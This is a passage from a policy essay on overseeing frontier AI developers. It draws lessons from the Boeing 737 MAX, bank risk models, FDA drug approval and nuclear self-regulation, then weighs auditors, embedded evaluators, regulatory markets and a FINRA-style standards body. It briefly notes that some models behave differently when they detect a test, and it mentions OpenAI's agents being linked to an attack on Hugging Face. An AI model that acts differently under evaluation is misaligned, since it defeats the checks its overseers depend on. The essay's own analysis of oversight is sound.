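| Developer's chief executive | The board, and sometimes shareholders | People the company harms, and state attorneys general | Regulators and courts, where a law applies |
| US president | Voters after a first term, or Congress by impeachment | People an order harms, though courts often defer | Congress, which usually needs two-thirds of each chamber to defeat a veto |
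| Federal agency head | The president | People a decision harms, with little review of export controls | The president, Congress and the courts |
| State legislators | Voters | People the law affects | Congress, by preemption, and the courts |
| European Commission | The European Parliament, by a two-thirds vote | Companies that it fines | EU courts, or legislators who change the law |

Some of these checks are weak in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman but could not keep him out, and a second-term president does not face reelection. Voters can still punish his party, as they did in November 2026, though they were electing a Congress rather than voting on AI policy.

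An ordinary person still has more ways to influence a government's decision than a company's. A nurse in Ohio who thinks a model is too dangerous can vote for a different senator, comment on an agency's proposed rule or join a campaign for a state law. She can't vote for Anthropic's directors unless she buys voting shares, and if she never uses Claude, she can't protest by giving it up. If the model harmed her, she could sue, but she would have to prove that it caused the harm.

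Some mistakes are also harder to correct than others. Anthropic got its models back after 18 days, and a court can order an agency to lift a ban, though even a temporary ban can do lasting damage if it delays a treatment that patients need. But once a developer has released a dangerous model for people to download, neither the developer nor a court can take back every copy.

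## Learning from industries where companies knew more than regulators

Frontier AI is too new for developers or governments to have a long record. But aircraft makers, banks, drug companies and nuclear plants have known more than their regulators for decades, and governments have dealt with them in very different ways. Four industries are too few to prove a general rule, and these four are famous partly because something went wrong in each. But companies had more expertise than regulators in all four, so expertise alone can't explain why some arrangements worked much better than others.

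### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new type of aircraft before American airlines can fly it. It has too few engineers to check every part, so for more than 50 years it has let some of the manufacturers' employees do part of the checking. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), regulators around the world do this because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Boeing paid these "authorized representatives", but they were supposed to act for the FAA when they judged whether a design met the agency's rules. In 2005 the FAA reorganised the system and gave manufacturers more authority.

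Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor was faulty, the software could force a plane that was flying normally into a dive.

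Boeing knew a good deal about this danger, and much of what it knew never reached the FAA:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.
- In 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new one might require more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed.
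- In 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but did not tell the FAA.
- In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, the FAA agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

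The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure caused Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 to crash, killing another 157 people.

The representatives had enough expertise to ask the right questions, but they worked for a company that was in a hurry. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The law did not require Boeing to tell the FAA about the 10-second test.

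The FAA deserves blame too. The committee found that its managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts to side with Boeing. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed it, yet the agency let it keep flying. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the United States did, although the FAA had certified it and knew it better than they did. The FAA said it wanted evidence linking the two crashes before it acted.

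(Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and they examined delegation only at Boeing. Other manufacturers' representatives may have done better.)

Congress reformed delegation in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and provide advisers for those employees to consult. Supervisors who interfere with those employees' work can be fined. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of a critical design feature.

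A defender of delegation can point to aviation's excellent safety record. In the nearly 16 years between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a large US passenger airline killed more than one person. Manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work during that time. Pilot training, air traffic control and independent crash investigators also contributed a lot to safety, so the record can't show how much delegation contributed. It also excludes the two MAX crashes, because they happened to foreign airlines. Still, a system that relied heavily on companies became very safe, which makes it hard to argue that a regulator must do all the technical work itself.

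### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and lenders. Capital absorbs losses, so regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount. Banks would often prefer to hold less, partly because governments tend to rescue large banks that fail.

Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, sorted loans into a few broad groups in 1988. A €10 million loan to a company generally required €800,000 of capital, whether the company was strong or close to bankruptcy. This gave banks a reason to choose riskier borrowers, whose loans paid more interest but required no more capital.

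Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. Lower estimates meant lower capital requirements. Banks knew their borrowers far better than officials did, so it made sense to use their expertise. Officials still had to approve each model, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total, and regulators did not have the staff to examine them all at once.

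*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested how accurate the estimates were. Of the 1,603 German banks in its sample, only 45 adopted the new method, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Officials approved the models in stages, which created a natural experiment. Two banks could lend to the same firm in the same year while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default within a year, so their estimates should have been about the same.

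The banks' estimates of default rates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected capital requirements. For a typical firm, this cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. If the rules had used actual default rates instead, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a recession that hurt a firm would have affected both banks that lent to it. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky. The gap was larger at banks short of capital, which had more to gain from a low estimate. In the delegation model's terms, these banks knew a lot and had a large bias.

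Behn and colleagues found that banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing loans when the new rules took effect, and that the worst underestimates were for loans made afterwards. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. The models may have become less reliable because bankers now had a reason to prefer low estimates. That should worry anyone who wants AI developers to measure their own risks, because it could happen in a company where nobody sets out to deceive the regulator.

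Regulators have since limited banks' discretion. Basel III will eventually prevent banks from using their own models to reduce their total risk figure below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method would give. The European Banking Authority also compares banks' models every year, and EBA (2026) reports continued progress in making them more consistent.

More recent evidence is encouraging. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) compared European banks' predictions with actual defaults from 2017 to 2024. For loans to small and medium-sized companies, the predicted default rate was on average 1.5 times the actual rate. Under realistic assumptions, estimates were clearly too low for only about 3 per cent of this lending, although a cruder test put the figure at 16.7 per cent.

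The German study covered different loans in earlier years, so these results don't contradict it. The averages also hide some weak banks, and government support during the pandemic probably kept defaults low. But Casellina and colleagues think better data and wider safety margins have helped. Banks still know more about their borrowers than officials do, but officials can wait a year and count the defaults.

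### Medicines and the burden of proof

Drug companies know more about a new drug than anyone else, because they invented it and ran the trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this by requiring companies to prove that the drug is safe and effective, and by employing scientists who can judge the evidence.

Congress created the first version of this system in 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Companies had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the agency did not object within 60 days.

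In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the month before. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and another pharmacologist, thought the evidence of safety was poor, so she asked for more. Each time she found an answer inadequate, the company had to resubmit its application, which restarted the 60-day review period. The company complained repeatedly to her and her superiors. When she read a report that thalidomide might damage patients' nerves, she also asked for evidence that it was safe during pregnancy.

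In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The usual count for the United States is 17 babies. Some of their mothers had taken tablets that Richardson-Merrell gave to doctors as an experimental drug.

Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, and she knew much less about the drug than the company did. She only had to notice that evidence of its safety was missing, and she had the power to refuse approval until the company provided it. If the FDA had been required to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, the company would probably have been selling it by the end of 1960.

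In 1962, Congress required the FDA's explicit approval for every new drug and made companies prove with well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. The FDA then reviewed about 3,400 products that had come onto the market under the old law and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective, even though the companies had been experts on these products. Today the FDA's statisticians often do their own analysis of the data on individual patients, so a company can't rely on a flattering summary.

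The main criticism of drug approval is that it takes too long. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and he thought patients had lost more from this than they gained. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, but others might have saved lives. Deaths from these delays get less public attention than injuries from bad drugs because patients who die waiting for a good drug usually never know about it. AIDS activists did know, and they surrounded the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to protest the delays.

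The FDA has since become faster. Drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that let it hire more reviewers, and its target for reviewing an ordinary new drug is now about a year or less from application. Hiring more experts reduced the delay without giving the decision back to companies, though the fees also made the agency partly dependent on the industry's money.

The FDA still makes serious mistakes. In 1995 it let Purdue Pharma state on the label of OxyContin, a strong opioid, that the drug's slow release was believed to reduce abuse, although no clinical study had shown this. The official who oversaw the review later went to work for Purdue. A regulator with experts and the power to refuse approval can stop a bad product, but only if its officials are willing to use both.

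### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

Nuclear power provides the best case for letting experts in an industry regulate one another. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

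A presidential commission investigated the accident, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes. INPO is a nonprofit funded by the companies that run nuclear plants. It sends teams of experienced plant staff, including people from other companies, to inspect each plant. It also sets standards, accredits training and shares lessons from accidents.

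INPO cannot close a plant, so it relies on other kinds of pressure. Every year, in a closed session, it shows the industry's chief executives a ranking of plants, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Its grades also affect what a company pays for insurance. The pro-nuclear blogger Devanney, who has a very low opinion of the federal regulator, says it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant that didn't belong to INPO.

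Companies had a strong reason to support this system. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers, the operators of all other reactors have to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. Another meltdown could also have turned the public against every plant in the country. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, takes its title from this shared danger.

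In 1980, American nuclear plants produced less than 60 per cent of the electricity they could have produced at full power. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) reports that the typical plant was able to produce about 91 per cent from 2007 to 2014. These figures mostly measure reliability, but a plant that rarely breaks down is usually safer as well. No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

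INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also became stricter after 1979. The NRC can shut down a plant, and INPO has sometimes needed it to. INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company much more harshly, and the company's top executives soon left.

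INPO and the NRC have also both missed dangers. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO's inspectors had not caught it, and the NRC had let the plant delay an inspection. Ellis, a former head of INPO, calls self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient". The two bodies still work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

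Ellis lists conditions that helped INPO succeed. The industry had been through one crisis that frightened everybody. Its companies mostly served separate regions, so they did not compete much. They used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to keep from each other. Membership was effectively compulsory, and INPO worked only on safety and did not lobby for the industry.

The oil industry has had trouble copying this. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission asked INPO's leaders for advice and recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. Claims Journal reports that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. The commission warned against putting it under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group, but in 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety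 there.

### What made the difference

The table compares the arrangements as they stood before the later reforms, except for medicines, where it describes the system after 1962.

| | Who checked the company | Could they refuse? | What evidence did they have? | Who bore the cost of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing's employees and the FAA | Yes, though Boeing's employees felt pressure not to | What Boeing chose to tell the FAA | Passengers, then Boeing |
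| Banks' models | Bank regulators | Yes | The models, but too many to check well | Shareholders, lenders and taxpayers |
| Medicines | The FDA | Yes | Trial data that the company had to supply | Patients, then the company |
| Nuclear power | INPO and the NRC | The NRC could | Inspections inside the plant | Neighbours of the plant, and every operator |

A regulator's power to refuse approval does little good without evidence. German officials could reject a bank's model, but they could not easily see that its estimates were too low. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

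The people who have the evidence must also be free to act on it. Boeing's representatives had better information than the FDA's reviewers usually do, but they worked for the company they were checking, whereas Kelsey's pay at the FDA did not depend on Richardson-Merrell.

Liability seems to have helped less than one might expect. The MAX crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, so using a second sensor would have saved it a great deal of money. Its managers presumably did not think a crash was likely, and they had a deadline to meet. An AI developer could likewise have strong financial reasons to avoid a disaster and still convince itself that the risk was worth taking.

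Making companies share the consequences of failure worked better in the nuclear industry, because it gave each company a reason to watch the others. A utility in Illinois had no power over a badly run plant in Pennsylvania, but it could send skilled staff to inspect the plant and could embarrass its chief executive in front of his peers. Of the four cases, this is the one in which companies' expertise was most useful for supervising other companies. Even there, a regulator with the power to shut a plant backed them up.

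### How AI differs

AI developers lack most of the conditions that helped INPO. They compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. If Anthropic had an accident, OpenAI would not have to pay for it and might gain customers. An accident bad enough to bring strict new laws would hurt them both, but this shared political risk is a much weaker incentive than a bill for $150 million per reactor.

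Developers have set up some joint bodies and made some joint promises. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop norms and support research, according to Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*. In September 2026, leaders of six companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. The L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* criticizes the accord for never mentioning government oversight. The accord also does not make the companies pay for each other's accidents, so they have less reason to inspect each other strictly.

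AI also changes faster than any of these industries. Boeing took more than five years to bring the 737 MAX from launch to certification, while a frontier developer may release several models in one year. Kreps notes that competition can lead companies to release new products before regulators can respond to the last ones. The German banking study used data up to 2012, and the version quoted here appeared in 2021. A study of AI developers with the same nine-year gap would describe models that nobody used any more. A review as long as the FDA's could take up most of a model's commercial life, so the complaint about delay is stronger for AI than for most drugs.

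AI is easier to regulate than aircraft in one respect, because developers can correct a model faster. Airlines had to ground the 737 MAX for about 20 months while Boeing fixed it. A developer can withdraw or update a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own computers and nobody else has a copy.

The lack of settled tests is a bigger problem. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, and a bank regulator can count defaults. Nobody can test as reliably whether a model would help start an epidemic, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Kreps adds that no clear line separates a useful AI system from one too dangerous to build, whereas nuclear weapons are easy to tell from conventional ones.

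Like AI today, medicine once lacked good tests. Many companies ran no proper trials of whether their drugs worked until a 1962 US law required them to. Requiring AI developers to prove that their models are safe might similarly push them to invent better tests. But if no test could show that a model was safe, the requirement would amount to a ban, and legislators would have to decide whether they wanted one.

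In all four industries, much of the regulation came only after people had died or lost a great deal of money. The L.A. Times describes an even slower response, in which doctors identified black lung disease in coal miners in the mid-19th century but the federal government did not regulate coal dust until 1969. Amodei, who has called for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, fears that if governments wait for similar harm before regulating AI, the rules could come too late to work. Aviation became safe partly because people could investigate each crash and change the next plane. If an AI accident killed millions of people, there might be no comparable chance to learn from it.

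## Getting expert knowledge without handing over the decision

A public body that wants to act before the first disaster has to learn what developers know. It needs people who understand frontier models, access to the models and related records, and some protection against the developer's interest in releasing them quickly. Most of the arrangements below provide only one or two of these, so a government would have to combine several.

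### Public testers and compulsory disclosure

Governments can employ their own testers, as Britain does at AISI and the United States at CAISI. Taxpayers fund the testers, so they have no client to please. They mainly supply expertise. Neither institute can stop a release, and both test the models that companies choose to show them.

A testing body can become useless without anyone closing it. A company that disliked the last report might hand over its next model a few days before release instead of a month before, or the government might forbid publication, as the Trump administration did with CAISI's assessments. Warning signs for outsiders would be reports that come out after the models are on sale or contain less detail than before.

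Disclosure laws give officials access to information that AI companies hold. The company bears the cost of complying, and officials can fine it for leaving something out. But the laws don't give officials the power to stop a model, and officials may not have anyone who can interpret what they receive. They also have to know what to ask for, which is hard when a company uses a model only internally.

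Employees can fill some of that gap. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Legal protection matters because companies can pressure staff to stay quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it. But whistleblowers can reveal only what they know. If officials keep learning about incidents from the newspapers, the disclosure law and the whistleblower channel are both failing.

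### Independent auditors

Companies have good reasons to keep some facts from the public. A detailed account of a model's safeguards, for example, would help people defeat them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want outside experts to inspect confidential information and publish conclusions that everyone else can use. Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards.

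Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the first, which is about the best anyone does now, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole, including the models it uses internally and how it makes decisions about safety. At the fourth and highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading developers. They concede that nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level.

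For now, even a very good audit cannot rule out that the company has deceived the auditor about something important. An audit also goes out of date quickly, because a developer can change a model or the software around it within days. The paper proposes that each audit state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them stops being true.

Another weakness is that developers usually pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Suppose the contract is worth $20 million to the auditor, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it from 10 to 50 per cent. The harsh report then costs the auditor $8 million on average. If officials have a 5 per cent chance of catching a lenient auditor and revoking its licence, worth $100 million, leniency costs only $5 million on average, so the auditor does better by being lenient. If that chance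 rises to 10 per cent, leniency costs $10 million and the auditor does better by being honest.

Brundage and colleagues want to raise that chance with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron and other accounting scandals. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could remove an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and industry. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from compulsory audits, but Brundage and colleagues are frank about how little current audits can establish.

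Ramzanali and Lenhart report that an Illinois law, SB 315, will soon make frontier developers pay for outside audits, and that California is preparing to choose and supervise organisations that verify AI risks. California's legislators worked on this in two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. A state needs to both require audits and choose and supervise the auditors, because Bullock's worry about lenient evaluators applies to any auditors that nobody supervises. The clearest sign of trouble would be developers dropping auditors soon after critical reports.

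An audit also does not stop anything unless somebody acts on a bad result. An agency with the power to block a release could do that, but Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require audits before they buy AI systems. A developer might care more about losing a large government contract than about a small fine.

### Evaluators inside the company

Unlike auditors, who visit, embedded evaluators stay inside the company they evaluate. Amodei proposed in his 12 September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that outside evaluators work inside the frontier developers. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

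By the end of November, METR had used Anthropic's internal data, at the company's invitation, to estimate how fast it was improving its models. This is a real gain in access, because no outsider could have made that estimate from public information. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei went further and asked Congress to require auditors with employee-like access. Until Congress does so, such access is voluntary, and a company can narrow or end it.

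An embedded evaluator could notice things nobody would think to ask about. Someone with live access to OpenAI's records in July might have connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face before the company did, but only if they were reading the right records out of an enormous number.

Working inside a company also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent, because they spend time with the people they are checking, come to like them, and may hope to work there one day. Boeing's authorised representatives had the best access of anyone and still felt pressure to keep quiet. Evaluators' independence depends most on who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can go to a public agency without the company's permission. METR relies mainly on donations rather than fees from developers, which helps with the first of these. If an embedded evaluator never publishes anything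 the company wanted to keep private, the public should suspect that it has lost its independence.

### Licensed private regulators

A government could also let private firms do the regulating. Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed this in *Regulatory Markets*, when Hadfield had a position at OpenAI and Clark worked at Anthropic, which he co-founded. They thought legislatures lacked the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, but that letting industry regulate itself left companies unaccountable to the public.

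Under their plan:

1. The government decides what regulation has to achieve, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. The law makes AI companies buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The regulators compete for these customers, which gives them a reason to invent better and cheaper methods.

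For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems are behaving. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would build such tools. The division of labour is attractive because elected officials would choose the goal and specialists the means. A private regulator could also work in several countries, with a licence from each.

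The plan works best where the government can count the results. If cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, officials can see that within a year or two. They can't judge regulators this way when the danger is a rare catastrophe. After ten years, a regulator whose companies run a 1 per cent chance of disaster every year would probably have the same clean record as one whose companies run a 0.1 per cent chance. The worse regulator would probably also be cheaper and less bothersome, so developers would prefer it.

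Hadfield and Clark don't claim that regulatory markets suit every problem. For frontier models, the government would have to judge private regulators by their methods rather than their results, and would need its own skilled staff to do so. The government should worry if developers keep moving to the regulator that refuses least often.

### Hassabis's standards body

Self-regulation currently has more support in Washington than any other compromise. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for it, usually under a public agency. It oversees brokers, the firms that buy and sell shares for customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission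 (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA.

Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of 2026. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also thought it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

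Fortune (2026) reports that the leading developers would pay for it, but most of the board would be independent. Hassabis suggested including winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella praised the proposal.

The Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Developers wanted more predictable treatment after the June suspension of Anthropic's models, and Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. The plan left open how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would run and how closely the SEC would supervise it.

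Amodei wanted the government itself to be the final judge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he compared his preferred agency to the FAA and wanted it to have the power from its first day to block a release. The difference would matter most in the early years, when Hassabis's body would rely on developers volunteering and one that expected to fail could stay away.

### How FINRA depends on the SEC

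The Financial Advisor's *Critics Slam Finra’s Industry Tilt At House Hearing* (2026) reports that FINRA has about 3,500 member firms with roughly 620,000 brokers. Most firms have to belong, because a broker that FINRA expels can hardly stay in business. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and fines them.

FINRA can do this because it has the government behind it. As Ramzanali and Lenhart point out, it enforces industry standards and federal securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century. Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier models, so a similar body for AI would have much less to enforce.

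The SEC's control used to be looser. The libertarian Cato Institute describes how Congress left stock exchanges largely in charge of themselves in 1934. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve, like a loaded shotgun behind the door, and hoped it would never need to use it. In 1975, because self-regulation had left too many gaps, Congress gave the SEC power over many more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. The SEC can now delete or rewrite the rules of any self-regulatory body it supervises.

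The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving a private body the power to coerce people unless public officials keep the final authority. In a recent case, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA, a private regulator of brokerages, probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. By the same reasoning, a private AI standards body might have to wait for a government agency to agree before blocking a model.

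The Cato Institute argues that a loosely supervised private body exercises public power without answering to the public, while a closely supervised one acquires the appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The institute would split the job among several specialised private bodies. For example, one for hacking risks could answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. These bodies would test models and develop standards, but only public agencies could fine a company, make it disclose information or suspend a model.

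A release decision needs a mix of knowledge, and this fits that mix better than a single AI body would. But many frontier models could help with both hacking and biology, so a developer might face several reviews of the same model at once. The institute also concedes that companies might look for the most lenient body.

### Objections to a FINRA for AI

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, the former Treasury official Graham Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of AI regulation but not all of it. He worries that Washington will create a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

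Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, is more hostile. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote its view that there is "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers, even with the SEC behind it. Better Markets expects an AI version of FINRA without such an agency behind it to do worse. In an August submission to Congress, Better Markets (2026) also complained that new official guidance on how banks should manage their models leaves out generative AI and AI agents, so banks have no rulebook for the systems it considers the riskiest and least understood.

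Events at FINRA in 2026 give these critics some support. In March, investor advocates told Congress that FINRA was drifting towards an "industry-first" attitude. InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* (2026) reports that it was working on a friendlier relationship with the firms it oversees and giving them a $100 million rebate. In June, FINRA published a review by two outside experts. According to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*, the review's 24 recommendations would address many of its members' complaints about enforcement. One would have staff consult a firm before sending it certain demands for information. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), from a small outlet called Bureaucracy Times, reports that FINRA has also asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on FINRA's board. That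 would be the most serious change, but the report needs confirmation.

Some of the proposed changes are just fair procedure, since a firm under investigation should hear in reasonable detail what it is accused of. The SEC was also softening its own enforcement at the time, so a government agency might have moved in the same direction. But a supervisor provides little protection if it relaxes along with the body it supervises.

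An AI version would also have the problem of having few members. FINRA has 3,500 member firms, so the average member contributes less than 0.03 per cent of the membership's total. If five frontier developers split the cost of a standards body equally, each would pay 20 per cent, and any one of them could cause a budget crisis by threatening to leave. Five companies can also agree on what they want much more easily than 3,500 can.

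### The case for industry-led rules

City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* makes the boldest case for self-regulation, arguing that nobody in government can or should work out how to regulate AI, so the companies causing the disruption will have to do it. This argument is close to Schmidt's claim that outsiders can't understand what is possible, and AISI's record is a good reason to doubt it.

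The article makes a better point about motive, drawing on the law professor Aram Gavoor, who argues that industries regulate themselves partly to keep the government away. If so, self-regulation can work even among selfish companies, as long as they believe harsher rules will follow if they fail. According to the article, the main obstacle is that AI companies tend to compete rather than cooperate. But the argument also implies that Congress should keep threatening harsher rules, so it is a poor reason to tell regulators to stand aside.

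Thomas (2026), who proposed a similar body in April, before Hassabis did, makes a more careful case in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. He thinks a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, which an industry-funded body could pay but Congress won't pay civil servants. At that price, FINRA's $100 million rebate would employ 100 engineers for a year. He also notes that the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so a nonprofit board that only its own members could remove might resist political pressure better than a government agency. The White House's treatment of Anthropic is a reason to take this argument seriously.

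*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an earlier proposal of this kind published in Lawfare, responds to the charge of capture by arguing that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a self-regulatory body would replace this with a formal process in which outsiders have a role. Expecting it to replace lobbying seems optimistic, since brokers still lobby Congress even though they have their own self-regulatory body, FINRA.

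Thomas's design has answers to several of the critics' objections:

- A tax on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. The law would set an upper and a lower limit.
- Independent board members would outnumber industry ones by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.
- The government supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's answer was inadequate. Thomas expects that without this pressure the body would write one set of rules and stop.
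- Models that a developer uses only internally would also have to pass safety tests.
- The body would impose lighter penalties such as extra testing. The supervisor could suspend a model or impose a large fine.

The rule for appointing new independent members is worrying because a candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry members as well as a majority of the independents. With 10 industry members, five could block any candidate. Thomas wants board members whom companies respect, but the companies could use this rule to exclude anyone who had criticised them effectively.

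The supervisor is a larger difficulty. Thomas thinks the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances for the job, and he would build a new supervisor around CAISI. (Thomas describes how another federal agency supervises the electricity grid's self-regulatory body, so Fortune seems to be wrong in reporting that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to oversee such bodies.) The supervisor would need many skilled people to approve every rule, hear appeals and step in when the private body fails, so self-regulation means the government needs fewer experts, but it still needs some. A supervisor that approved everything the industry's body sent it would probably lack either the skill to spot problems or the courage to object.

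Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry fees and high salaries. He answers that Congress never does this for agencies but has repeatedly done it for self-regulatory bodies. That is a reasonable political judgement about what Congress will pay for, but it doesn't address who ought to decide.

### The White House accord

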